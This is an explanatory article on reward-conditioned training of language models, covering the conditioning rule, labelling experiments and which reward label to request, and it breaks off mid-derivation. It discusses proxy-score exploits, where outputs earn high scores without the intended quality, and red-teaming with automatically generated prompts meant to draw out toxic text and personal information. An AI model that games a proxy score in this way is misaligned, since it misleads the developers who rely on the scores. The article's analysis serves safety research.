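# Reward-conditioned training of language models and the risks of requesting high reward

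## What reward-conditioned training is and where it comes from

Reward-conditioned training is a method for steering a language model with scores. A developer gives each training text a short label that records how well the text scored, trains the model on the labeled texts, and later puts the label for a high score before the model's answer to a new request. The model then continues with the kind of text that followed that label in training. The method is an alternative to the reinforcement learning that developers commonly use to turn raw language models into assistants. Its advocates have argued that it is simpler and cheaper, and some have argued that it is also safer.

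A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. In next-token training, the developer adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in existing text. This procedure applies equally to good and bad text. If a tenth of the answers to some question in the training data are rude, a well-trained model will answer rudely about a tenth of the time.

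Reinforcement learning from human feedback further trains a language model to produce good text. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. Developers first train the model on answers that people wrote. They then train a second network, the reward model, on pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Finally, the PPO algorithm (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model towards answers that get a high number. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, keeps the language model near its starting point. According to *RRC* (2026), reward models are now either discriminative, which means they output a number, or generative, which means they write out which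 of two answers is better.

### The three steps

Reward-conditioned training keeps the scores and drops the PPO stage.

1. A scorer gives every training text a score. The scorer can be a rule, a classifier, a reward model, another language model acting as judge, or a human rater.
2. The developer turns each score into a reward label, which may be a special token, a word, a number or a short critique, places it before the text, and runs ordinary next-token training on the result. This is conditional training. Low-scoring texts can stay in the data under their low labels.
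3. At deployment the developer supplies a requested label, normally the top label (the highest one that training used), and the model writes the rest.

Hu and colleagues used a simple label, the reward model's score written as a number between the user's instruction and the answer. They then asked one trained model the same question about how to improve time management, changing only the number. With a requested score of 5, the model produced a helpful list of steps. With 0, it replied with a question of its own, and with −5, it produced a garbled instruction to write Python code about differential equations.

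Training teaches a reward-conditioned model to write texts that fit their reward labels, whether those are high or low, rather than to aim for a high score. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) explains that an attempt with a middling reward is a perfect example of how to earn that reward, even though it doesn't show how to do the task well. A developer can therefore train the model on all the attempts, including the mediocre ones.

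### The rule an ideally trained model follows

Suppose the model has unlimited data and learns from it perfectly. Write x for the prompt, y for an output and r for a label. Bayes' rule then fixes how often each output appears when the developer requests r:

p(y | x, r) = p(y | x) × p(r | x, y) / p(r | x)

The term p(y | x) is the base distribution, which is the outputs the model would give without a label, in the proportions found in its training data. The term p(r | x, y) is the chance that the scorer gives label r to output y. The denominator is the same for every output and only makes the probabilities add up to one. An output's probability is therefore proportional to how common it was in the training data multiplied by how likely it was to earn the label. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive this formula for agents that choose actions in *When does return-conditioned supervised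 learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also presents it, as a reweighting of the behaviour that produced the data.

Take a prompt with four possible answers.

| Answer | Base probability | Chance of earning the top label | Product | Probability when the developer requests the top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
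| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The products add up to 0.29, and dividing each by 0.29 gives the last column. The best answer, D, rises from 10% to 31%, but C remains slightly more frequent because it was twice as common to begin with. Answer A, which gets the top label only one time in ten, still makes up about one reply in seven.

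A maximiser, which always picks the output with the highest expected score, would choose D every time and get the top label in 90% of cases. The conditioned model gets it in about 51% of cases, compared with 29% for the base distribution.

The probabilities in the table lie between 0 and 1 because raters disagree, or because each "answer" stands for a family of different wordings. Some scorers always give the same text the same label. With such a scorer, requesting the top label amounts to sampling from the base distribution and discarding every text that didn't get that label. The remaining texts keep their old proportions to one another, so the model still isn't searching for the best text.

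Under this rule, conditioning can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of 1 / p(r | x), about 3.4 in this example, because p(r | x, y) cannot exceed 1. An answer that had a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and always earned the top label would rise to about 3.4 in 10,000.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives a starker example, in which two options have success rates of 49.5% and 50.5% and appear equally often in the data. Conditioning on success raises the average success rate from 50% to 50.005%, one hundredth of the gain from always choosing the better option. Russo proves that, in general, exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, and that it helps a lot only where the choice between options made a large difference to the outcome.

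That guarantee covers a request for success itself. Requesting a particular high return can go badly wrong when luck is involved, as an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, and another gives 1 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. An agent trained on an even mixture of the two and asked for a return of exactly 1 will always choose the second action, because only that action ever gave 1. Its average return will be 0.01, compared with 0.5 in the training data and 0.99 for an agent that maximises average return.

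Conditioning on high reward and maximising reward can therefore produce different results, and this difference has drawn safety researchers to the method. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a 2022 blog post, illustrates the appeal with pictures of cats. Adjusting an image to maximise a classifier's "cat" output produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur, while asking a generative model for the sort of picture that people caption "cat" produces a normal-looking cat. The hope is that an agent conditioned on a high score would behave like a competent human, where a maximiser might do something bizarre. The post describes its safety arguments as suggestive sketches, which seems fair, since the analogy assumes that the captions are right.

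### From game-playing agents to language models

The method came out of research on agents that play games and control simulated robots. These agents traditionally learned to predict how much reward an action would bring and chose actions based on the predictions. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) made reward an input instead. The agent receives a command, such as to collect a certain amount of reward within a certain time, and outputs an action. It can be trained on past experience, because any stretch of experience is a correct example of how to collect the amount of reward that was collected in it.

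Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) turned this into a working algorithm in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. In a small enough environment, the algorithm can take all recorded stretches that began in a given situation and earned a given reward in a given number of steps, and count what share began with each action. When there are too few records to count, a neural network estimates these shares. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not formally maximise expected returns. To reach high returns, they had to add selection to the method by training only on the best episodes and requesting returns at or somewhat above the average of the top ones.

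Kumar and colleagues, working at the same time, found that their agents achieved roughly the returns requested, although final performance lagged behind the best standard algorithms. In their derivation, the model learns which behaviour goes with each return, and a separate rule decides which return to request. The improvement comes from that rule, so the choice of which return to request matters a great deal.

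Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) popularised the idea with *Decision Transformer*. They wrote each game as a sequence of tokens (the return still to come, the situation, the action, and so on) and trained a GPT-style network to predict the actions. To play, they entered a target return and subtracted each reward as it arrived. One of their tests shows that conditioning can work well even with poor data. In a small grid world, an agent must pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time. A Decision Transformer trained on only 10,000 random games succeeded 94.6% of the time when asked for success, and a model that imitated only the successful games succeeded 95.1% of the time. The near tie is expected, because requesting success and discarding failures select the same behaviour.

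Chen and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the Decision Transformer "simply outputs the optimal actions", and *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a tutorial, describes setting the reward to its maximum as the way to get the best action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that this requires nearly deterministic outcomes, a requested return that matches what the best behaviour can achieve, and data that contains that return often enough to learn from. Writing text meets the first condition better than many games do, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. However, the scoring can still involve chance, and the data may not contain enough high-scoring examples.

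Work on agents has continued. *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists successors that condition on demonstrations or on future states as well as on returns.

Researchers applied the method to language models in 2022 and 2023. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) combined the Decision Transformer's return token with control codes, the short tags that earlier language models used to select a style or subject, and repeated the training cycle on the model's own outputs. Other researchers then used labels in pretraining, and Hu and colleagues used them as a substitute for PPO. A text usually gets one score as a whole, so there is no remaining return to update at each step. Much of the appeal was that the method needed less computation. Hu and colleagues report that their methods used around 9% of the computing resources that PPO needed. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, their conditioned model averaged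 7.06 and their PPO model 7.02, a difference best treated as a tie.

### Why the score is nearly always a proxy

In a video game, the score is the goal and the machine computes it, but text has no built-in score. The intended quality is whatever the developer wants from the output, such as answers that are true, useful and harmless, and nobody can check a hundred thousand texts for that by hand. A scorer instead gives each text a proxy score, which measures the intended quality imperfectly. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also uses a proxy in its mathematics, substituting the reward model's own score for the true reward because training on pairs of answers never reveals the true reward.

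Suppose a garage pays its mechanics according to customer ratings. A mechanic can earn a ten by repairing the brakes, or by washing the car and leaving the brakes alone, because the customer notices that the car is clean but cannot see the brakes. The rating is the proxy score, and sound brakes are the intended quality. Washing the car without repairing the brakes is an exploit, which is an output that earns a high proxy score without the intended quality.

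Scorers for text have the same blind spots. Hu and colleagues ranked their models' answers by hand for richness of content, clarity and friendliness of tone, but deliberately left out truthfulness, so a false answer could have ranked first. Lu and colleagues took their toxicity scores from a commercial service that they call imperfect and socially biased.

The conditioning rule measures quality only by the proxy score. The term p(r | x, y) is the chance that an output earns the label, and both exploits and honest answers can earn it. Chen and colleagues offered a reason for optimism. Standard algorithms fit an estimate of future reward and then optimise against it, which exploits the estimate's errors, and the Decision Transformer has no such step. But the labels in their experiments came from the tasks' own rewards. When a reward model assigns the labels, its errors are already in them before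 conditional training begins.

Under the rule alone, a developer who asks for a high score gets more of whatever tended to receive that label, within the limit set by the base distribution. How much of that is intended quality depends on what the scorer missed and how common exploits were in the data.

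## Labelling the data and training on it

A developer decides what a high score will mean by labelling the training data. The scorer and its cut-offs determine p(r | x, y), the chance that an output earns a given label. The share of the data that receives the label determines p(r | x), which limits how far requesting that label can shift the model. The model is then trained on ordinary next-token prediction, so most of the design work is in the labelling.

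Four experiments cover most of the options for labelling data and training on it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) marked sentences as good or bad while pretraining small models (training them from scratch on general text). Hu and colleagues added their numerical labels during fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labelled web documents with the name of their source site. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had one language model grade another's training documents, and tested the method on models with 7.5 billion and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

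| Experiment | Scorer | Text covered by one label | Form of the label | Does the model learn to predict the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Classifier or rules | Sentence or line of code | Two special tokens | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | Reward model | Answer | Number | No |
| Gao and colleagues | None (the source stands in) | Document | Site name | No |
| Cui and colleagues | Judging language model | Document | Five verbal grades, or a critique | Yes in pretraining, no in fine-tuning |

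### Choosing the scorer

People cannot grade billions of tokens by hand, so they contribute indirectly by supplying the ratings that developers use to train classifiers and reward models.

Labelling data with rules takes little compute and applies the same test every time. To get tidier code, Korbak and colleagues scored Python files with a standard program that counts violations of PEP 8, the language's style guide. To keep personal information out of the output, they used a detector that combines patterns for items such as email addresses and card numbers with a small model that recognises names. For offensive text, they used Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. Each scorer looks only for a particular kind of fault, so a false or useless sentence passes if it is inoffensive and contains no personal information, and the style checker doesn't check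 whether the code works.

A reward model covers more of what people want, but its score comes without reasons. Hu and colleagues used one trained on datasets that emphasized helpfulness.

A judging language model can apply any criteria the developer writes down. Cui and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and gave it a rubric with five headings: writing style, expertise, educational value, density and accuracy of facts, and efficiency. The judge scores each document from 1 to 5 under each heading, then gives an overall score and a critique of one or two sentences. In one published example, a worked answer on how to test statistically whether dogs are heavier than cats got 5 under every heading. In another, a correct and concise lesson on the converse and contrapositive of "If I live in Los Angeles, then I live in California" got 3 overall, because the judge rated it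 as basic and its facts as too well known. The second document may not be worse training material. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may grade more strictly in some subjects than in others.

Judging a token can take much less computation than training on it. Cui and colleagues count six operations per parameter for each token in training, and two per parameter for each token that the judge reads or writes. Training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on one token therefore takes 45 billion operations. Judging a token takes about 6 billion, counting only the roughly 3 billion parameters that the judge uses at a time. The developer needs to judge the data only once and can reuse the scores in later passes and later runs. Judging adds proportionally more computation when the judge is large relative to the model being trained. Gao and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write a short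 topic for each document, which took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as much as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model.

### Using the source as a label

A document's source takes no extra work to record and is often a clue to its quality. Gao and colleagues put the site name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests. A model trained without site names averaged 55.7 on the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. These results come from single runs, although the researchers give evidence that repeated runs would vary little. They also found gains at four model sizes and on three collections of web text.

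The developer can then request a source by starting the prompt with its web address. On a test of common-sense questions with no worked examples, the model scored 60.9 with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content. Wikipedia's address also made toxic output less likely. Even invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com helped, so the model must have used the words in them.

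When the researchers replaced every site name with a random string, the average was still 56.7, so knowing which documents belong together was enough for the model to learn faster. This counts against the explanation that the labels helped by telling the model which documents were good. A developer who sees faster training with quality labels therefore can't assume that the quality information caused it.

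A source is also a crude measure of quality, because every document takes on the reputation of its site. Nobody has to state which sources count as good until someone picks one at deployment.

### Sentences or whole documents

Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training worked substantially better when they labelled each sentence, or each line of code, than when they labelled larger units. This makes sense for faults like insults. A long article with one abusive quotation might get a low score as a whole, and the model would see hundreds of harmless sentences under the low label, whereas labelling each sentence would give the low label only to the abusive part.

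With shorter units, a scorer that reads one sentence at a time can miss problems that depend on the rest of the text. Even a style violation on one line of Python can depend on the lines before it. Shorter units also leave labels scattered through the text. In the code task, the researchers let the model write a "good" label before each new line and removed these labels afterwards.

Some qualities of a text can hardly be judged one sentence at a time. Whether an explanation teaches well depends on its order and completeness, which is a reason to label whole documents, as Cui and colleagues did. The evidence for labelling shorter units instead is strongest for faults that a scorer can locate.

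### How finely to grade, and where to put the cut-offs

With two labels, the model trains on many examples of each, and it is obvious which one the developer should request. The cut-off between them matters a great deal. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues labelled a sentence "good" only if its estimated toxicity was below 0.00056. About 5% of sentences qualified. For personal information and code style, the cut-off was zero, so one detected item of personal information made a sentence "bad", and one detected style violation made a line of code "bad".

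A strict cut-off keeps borderline text out of the high label. By the conditioning rule, a label that covers 5% of the data can multiply an output's probability by at most 20, and one that covers half the data by at most 2. The drawback is that "good" then covers only a small share of the text, and "bad" covers nearly everything else, most of it harmless. Anyone who can enter the "bad" token can still use it to request bad text.

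Using more grades preserves more of the ordering. Cui and colleagues converted the judge's overall score into five grades: "low", "medium-low", "medium", "medium-high" and "high". Examples can be spread unevenly across fixed grades like these. In one collection of code, only about 3.5% of documents reached the top grade, and in carefully selected fine-tuning data the scores were bunched together.

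The researchers therefore tried comparisons for the fine-tuning data. The judge saw two examples at a time and chose the one that would be more useful for training, with each example taking part in seven comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model then gave each example a strength γ, where the probability that example i beats example j is exp(γᵢ) / (exp(γᵢ) + exp(γⱼ)). The researchers split the ranking into grades at the 10th, 30th, 60th and 85th percentiles, so the top grade always holds 15% of the examples. On the one dataset where they tried this, the average test score was 46.1, against 45.4 with the original grades and 43.7 without labels. The improvement is small, and it may not be due to the ranking, because the comparison prompt also used different criteria, such as whether the answer was correct.

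Numeric labels make still finer distinctions. Hu and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then wrote them to one decimal place. The model has to learn that 2.3 and 2.4 mean nearly the same thing, but its earlier exposure to numbers should help. The method is weakest at the extremes, because few training examples have very high scores.

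A written critique can also include the reasons for a document's score. For example, it can record that a document is accurate but shallow, while a single grade would combine those two judgements. At deployment, the developer can then describe the text they want, but the number of possible requests is unlimited, and somebody has to search for a good one.

### How the label enters training

The developer can add new tokens to the model's vocabulary to serve as labels, or write the labels in ordinary words. A new token has no other meaning, and software can easily block it. Korbak and colleagues, for example, set the probability of the "bad" token to zero while their models were writing. But adding new tokens to a model that has already been trained is disruptive. They started the new tokens' embeddings at the average of the existing ones, plus a little noise, and both capability and the scores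 they were trying to improve still dropped notably during the first 100 million tokens of further training.

Writing the grades in ordinary words, as Cui and colleagues did, avoids this problem because a model trained on English has already learned, to some extent, that "high" is above "medium". But such words may also affect a model that was never trained on labels, so a fair comparison has to give that model the same prefixes, as theirs did.

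The next choice is whether the model should learn to predict the label as well as the text. When the label counts as part of the training text, the model fits

log p(r, y | x) = log p(r | x) + log p(y | x, r).

The first term is the model's prediction of the label before any text has been written. Only the second term matters when the developer supplies the label, and a model with unlimited capacity would learn it equally well whether or not it was also trained on the first. A real model uses some of its capacity to predict the label. Gao and colleagues report that training on the site names slightly hurt performance in preliminary experiments, so they left them out of the loss. Cui and colleagues kept the labels in, reasoning that the model would learn how feedback relates to documents. Neither experiment compared the two options on quality labels, so it is unclear which is better for them.

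Some text should probably stay unlabelled. The models that Gao and colleagues trained only on labelled documents averaged 50.3 when tested without a label, well below the 55.7 from ordinary training. Mixing in 10% of unlabelled documents throughout training raised the average to 56.4, and saving them for the end raised it to 56.7. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences unlabelled and found that capability improved slightly while scores barely worsened. They also note that the developers of Google's PaLM 2 labelled only a fraction of its pretraining data and got good results on toxicity.

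### The founding experiment

Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. For each of the three tasks they compared ordinary pretraining with five ways of using the scores:

- Conditional training, with "good" and "bad" tokens.
- Filtering, which drops low-scoring documents and repeats the rest until the model has seen the same number of tokens.
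- Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the tokens in low-scoring sentences.
- Reward-weighted regression, which multiplies each sentence's influence on training by exp(R/β), where R is its score and β sets how much the score matters.
- Advantage-weighted regression, which does the same after subtracting the model's own estimate of the score.

They then generated 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and scored them for toxicity. The average score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, which was about thirteen times lower and still falling when training ended. The same classifier had labelled the training data, so the scores show how well the model learned that classifier's standard. An independent measure might give a different ratio.

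The result also shows that the model did not follow the labels perfectly. A model that obeyed the conditioning rule exactly would write only sentences below the cut-off of 0.00056, but the measured average was about twice that. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers scored whole samples and supplied the "good" token only once, at the start.

To estimate how much capability the models had lost, the researchers measured the KL divergence between each model's output distribution and that of GPT-3, a much larger model. Conditional training was the only method that offered one of the best trade-offs between capability and unwanted content on all three tasks. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests taken after further training, the toxicity model scored 71.4 with labels and 72.1 without, and the personal-information model scored 72.5 with labels and 72.1 without.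 But on HumanEval, where a model must write code that passes tests, the labelled model did worse than both the ordinary model and the one trained on filtered data. The two weighted methods lowered the unwanted content only slightly and reduced capability more, while unlikelihood training did well on toxicity and poorly on the other two tasks.

The researchers also attacked the models with prompts that InstructGPT, an instruction-following model from OpenAI, wrote to draw out the unwanted content. In each round, InstructGPT received four earlier prompts, with successful ones more likely to be chosen, and wrote twenty more. After ten rounds, the labelled models' average scores on toxicity and personal information were still up to ten times better than those of the ordinary models. But every model's scores kept getting worse with each round, with no clear sign of levelling off.

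The worst cases were less reassuring than the averages, because a low average score did not guarantee a low maximum. On toxicity, the most effective prompt produced an average score of 0.96 in the ordinary model and 0.16 in the labelled one. But the labelled model did worse on personal information, scoring 0.058 against 0.036, and it leaked the most when the prompt was a list of similar email addresses. It also did worse on code style, scoring 0.71 against 0.41. Each attack was a separate search, so some of these differences may be luck.

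### Labelling from the start or only at the end

Most developers add human feedback after pretraining. To imitate this, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining and switched to labelled text for the rest. On personal information, the model that had labels throughout scored 0.0013, the one that had them for the second half scored 0.0018, and the one that had them for the last tenth scored 0.0023. Under attack, the fully labelled model took ten rounds to become as bad as a late-labelled model was after the first.

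The researchers conclude that it is better to train models on desirable behaviour from the outset than to have them learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it. That may be right, but the experiment varied both when the labels were introduced and how much labelled text each model saw. The model that had labels from the start saw twice as much labelled text as the second model and ten times as much as the third. The late models also had to learn two new tokens, and the disruption during the first 100 million tokens took up about a third of the shortest run. A test of timing alone would move the same amount of labelled text from the end of training to the beginning.

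The comparison also omits reinforcement learning, the main alternative. The researchers tried it with a KL penalty for the late stage, but dropped it because their results were not competitive with the simpler methods. In the fine-tuning experiment by Hu and colleagues, with an 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning and conditioning performed equally well.

### Quality labels in larger models

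Cui and colleagues used labels to make models more capable, whereas the earlier experiment had mostly used them to suppress faults. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on Dolmino, a dataset of about 106 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and web text. They labelled only two collections, one of mathematics and one of code, which together made up about 22% of the training tokens.

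The labelled model averaged 48.7 on eight tests, compared with 43.1 for a model trained on the same text without labels. It scored 50.2 compared with 35.8 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 53.9 compared with 42.2 on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. General-knowledge scores differed less, and the labelled model scored two points lower on one science test.

The same method raised the average from 46.8 to 53.1 in a model that had already trained on 95 billion other tokens. Without a label at test time, this model scored 46.8, the same as the model trained without labels, so the benefit came from being able to request better text. With site names, by contrast, training on labels helped even when the model got no label at test time.

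Labelling the whole of Dolmino produced almost the same average, 53.2, but the GSM8K score rose to 68.5 and the MATH score fell back to 39.8. The researchers suspect that the GSM8K score is due to the training data containing GSM8K's own practice questions. They recommend labelling only the subjects in which the judge can distinguish good data from bad.

The reported compute savings are also large. On mathematics and code, labelled models reached a given score with up to 2.8 times less compute than unlabelled ones, even after counting the compute used by the judge. On the mixed data, the saving for code was up to 3.1 times.

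The results are more mixed later in training. The researchers took checkpoints of a 12-billion-parameter model after 12 trillion and 18 trillion tokens and trained them further on mathematics or code.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 trillion tokens | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| Further training without labels | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| Further training with labels | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
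| After 18 trillion tokens | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| Further training without labels | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| Further training with labels | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

Labels helped on every test when training began from the earlier starting point. From the later one, the extra mathematics training made the model worse at mathematics, and labels reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Scores on HumanEval rose eleven points above the starting model's, while scores on MBPP, another test of short Python programs, fell.

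In fine-tuning, the grades raised the overall averages by 0.8 to 1.7 points on three datasets. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to the data, which had already been selected for quality and so left less for the labels to distinguish.

### Which grade worked best

The top label produced only the third-best results in the model that continued from 95 billion tokens and then trained on Dolmino.

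| Requested label | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| Low | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Medium-low | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| Medium | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| Medium-high | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| High | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

The second-highest grade gave the best average score, the 53.1 quoted above. The top grade scored highest on GSM8K, however. The lowest grade tied for first on MBPP, which suggests that the grades had little to do with performance on that test.

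The mismatch between the requested grade and performance was clearest for code. When the researchers trained the model on a collection of code alone, requesting "medium-low" gave the best scores on both programming tests, with 44.8 on HumanEval and 60.6 on MBPP. Requesting "high" gave 36.0 and 50.3. Only about 3.5% of the collection was graded "high", and much of that was written to a template. Requests for "high" also produced longer MBPP programs, averaging 1,474 characters against 915 for "medium-low", and these programs more often tried to load libraries that the test did not provide.

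Cui and colleagues say their rubric describes good general prose. It covers qualities such as writing style and educational value, but not whether code is correct, modular or efficient. They think it probably rewarded conventional-looking code. They give the same explanation for a loss on MBPP in the version with critiques, where the labelled model scored 47.5 and the unlabelled one 49.6. This explanation seems plausible, but confirming it would require a rubric written for code.

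On MBPP, a label also changed something that nobody meant to grade, the names of the functions. The test calls each program by a particular function name, which appears in the prompt. Without a label, the model used a wrong name in 3.9% of its attempts. With "high", it did so in 58.3%, replacing names like find_Volume with longer ones like calculate_triangular_prism_volume, and its score fell from 49.6 to 21.8. The researchers treat this as an artefact of the test, and all their other MBPP results use a changed prompt that fixes the name in advance. With that prompt, the model scores higher with any label than with none. The programs themselves were no worse under "high", since those with the right name passed slightly more often than without a label. But the label still did some harm, because the code would also have failed for a programmer who asked for a function with a given name.

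### Grades against critiques

On the mixed data, replacing the five grades with written critiques raised the average score from 53.1 to 55.7. Scores rose by 18.3 points on GSM8K and 4.4 on HumanEval, but fell by 5.1 on MATH.

Part of this difference may come from the search for a good request. Cui and colleagues had a coding assistant write 50 candidate critiques, such as "A masterclass in technical documentation", and tried them all on the tests before choosing. There were only five grades to try. The more options a developer tries on a test, the higher the best score tends to be by chance. Choosing the request on separate questions would have removed this advantage.

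The unlabelled model had the same choice of prefixes, and it improved too. It averaged 49.6 with the best critique in front of the prompt, compared with 46.8 in the experiment with grades. On MATH its score rose from 39.6 to 48.7, higher than the 46.5 scored by the model trained on critiques. So nearly three points of the apparent benefit of critiques did not require labelling. The remaining gap of about six points is a better estimate of what training on critiques added, and it is about the same as the gap for grades.

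### Labelling against filtering

Instead of labelling the data, a developer who wants only high-scoring text could filter out the rest and train on what remains. The argument for keeping low-scoring text is that it still teaches the model about language and the world, and the label marks it as text to avoid imitating. High-quality text is also limited, and a model trained repeatedly on the same small set may start to memorise it.

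Cui and colleagues tested the second point on mathematics. They trained on the top grade alone, on the top two and on the top three, for up to eight passes. Performance with only the top grade began to fall after a certain amount of computation, while performance with the larger sets kept improving, and three grades did better than two. This is good evidence that discarding too much data hurts performance, but weaker evidence that labels help, because all three sets had labels and nobody trained on the same sets without them. They left out the lowest two grades, so the experiment doesn't show whether very poor text is worth keeping.

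Korbak and colleagues compared the methods more directly, and filtering did well. It ranked first or second on the scores for most tasks, beat conditional training on code style, and was the only method to match ordinary training on HumanEval with many attempts. But it lost more capability than any other method on personal information and code style, as measured against GPT-3. The filter kept the best quarter of whole documents, so the model saw each of them four times, while the labels applied to individual sentences. Some of labelling's advantage may therefore come from working sentence by sentence.

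In fine-tuning, the evidence on filtering depends on who judges the models. Hu and colleagues filtered out all answers with below-average scores. GPT-4 gave the filtered model 6.05 and the model it started from 6.45, so filtering apparently did harm, but human raters ranked the filtered model higher. GPT-4 and the human raters both ranked the reward-conditioned model above the filtered one.

Labelling seems safer than filtering when good data is scarce or the scorer is unreliable, since a wrong label loses less than a wrong deletion. Filtering is still a strong alternative when good data is plentiful and the model should never reproduce a particular fault, and it leaves no low label for anyone to request. The missing experiment would train one model on all the data with labels and another on only the best data without labels, using the same scorer, unit of text and amount of computation.

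All these experiments had the advantage of labelling existing text that nobody had written to please the scorer, so exploits could enter only by accident. Their good results therefore apply to text of this kind. The experiments did not test text from a model that had already trained on the same scorer's labels.

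## Choosing which label to request at deployment

A model trained on labelled text can write under any label it has seen, so the developer has to choose which one to supply. Cui and colleagues got their best average results from the second-highest grade, even though the highest is the obvious choice. There are also theoretical reasons to be cautious about requesting the top label.

### Three rules for making a request

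In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks describes three ways to ask for high reward.

- Request a fixed score. The developer picks a score that would be good enough and always asks for it. Marks compares this to a satisficer, an agent that settles for an adequate result.
- Request a percentile of past scores. The developer looks up, say, the 95th percentile of the scores recorded so far and asks for that, raising the request as scores improve.
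- Sample the request. For each output, the developer draws a score at random, with a weight that grows exponentially with the score, and asks for whatever score comes up.

The rules differ most when a few outputs have extreme scores. Suppose nearly all answers to a prompt score between 0 and 3, but one in 10,000 scores 10.

| Score of the answer | Base distribution | Request exactly 2 | Request the top 30% | Exponential rule, weight exp(score) |
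|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.99% | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 20% | 100% | 66.6% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 10% | 0% | 33.3% | 29.1% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0% | 0.03% | 31.9% |

The answer that scored 10 may be brilliant, or the scorer may have made a mistake. A request for a score of exactly 2 never produces it, and a request for the top 30% produces it about once in 3,000 replies. The exponential rule produces it in nearly a third of replies.

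Marks prefers the percentile rule, which turns the model into a quantilizer, meaning that it samples at random from the best-scoring fraction of the base distribution. This limits how much the rule can raise the probability of any output. He is more nervous about the exponential rule, because a very high score can outweigh how rare a behavior was in the training data.

A commenter on the post objected that the percentile rule could also change abruptly. An agent that had only seen scores around 100 might see one of 10,000 and conclude that the 95th percentile was far higher than it had thought. Marks replied that the percentile should come from the stored record of scores, not from the model's guess. If the record holds 10,000 attempts, the top 5% contains 500 of them, and the outlier is only one of the 500. This seems right as long as software computes the percentile, but it would not protect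 a developer who asked the model for "a top 5% result" and left the model to decide what that meant.

Developers who train on grades have already applied something like the percentile rule when setting their cut-offs. In the toxicity experiment by Korbak and colleagues, for example, requesting the "good" token meant asking for roughly the best 5% of sentences. But that percentage is for the whole dataset, and the share can vary between prompts. Half the answers to an easy question might earn the top label, but only one in a thousand answers to a hard question. Requesting that label would then mean asking for an ordinary answer to the easy question and a very unusual one to the hard question.

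### Why the exponential rule matches reinforcement learning

The exponential rule gives the same result as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Marks sketches the proof in an appendix. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reaches the same formula.

Fix a prompt. Write p(y) for the base distribution, s(y) for the score of output y, and π(y) for the distribution that the trained model will follow. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the π that maximises

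J(π) = Σ π(y) s(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / p(y)].

The first sum is the average score. The second is the KL divergence from the base distribution, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from it.

1. Define a target distribution π\*(y) = p(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange to get s(y) = β log[π\*(y) / p(y)] + β log Z.
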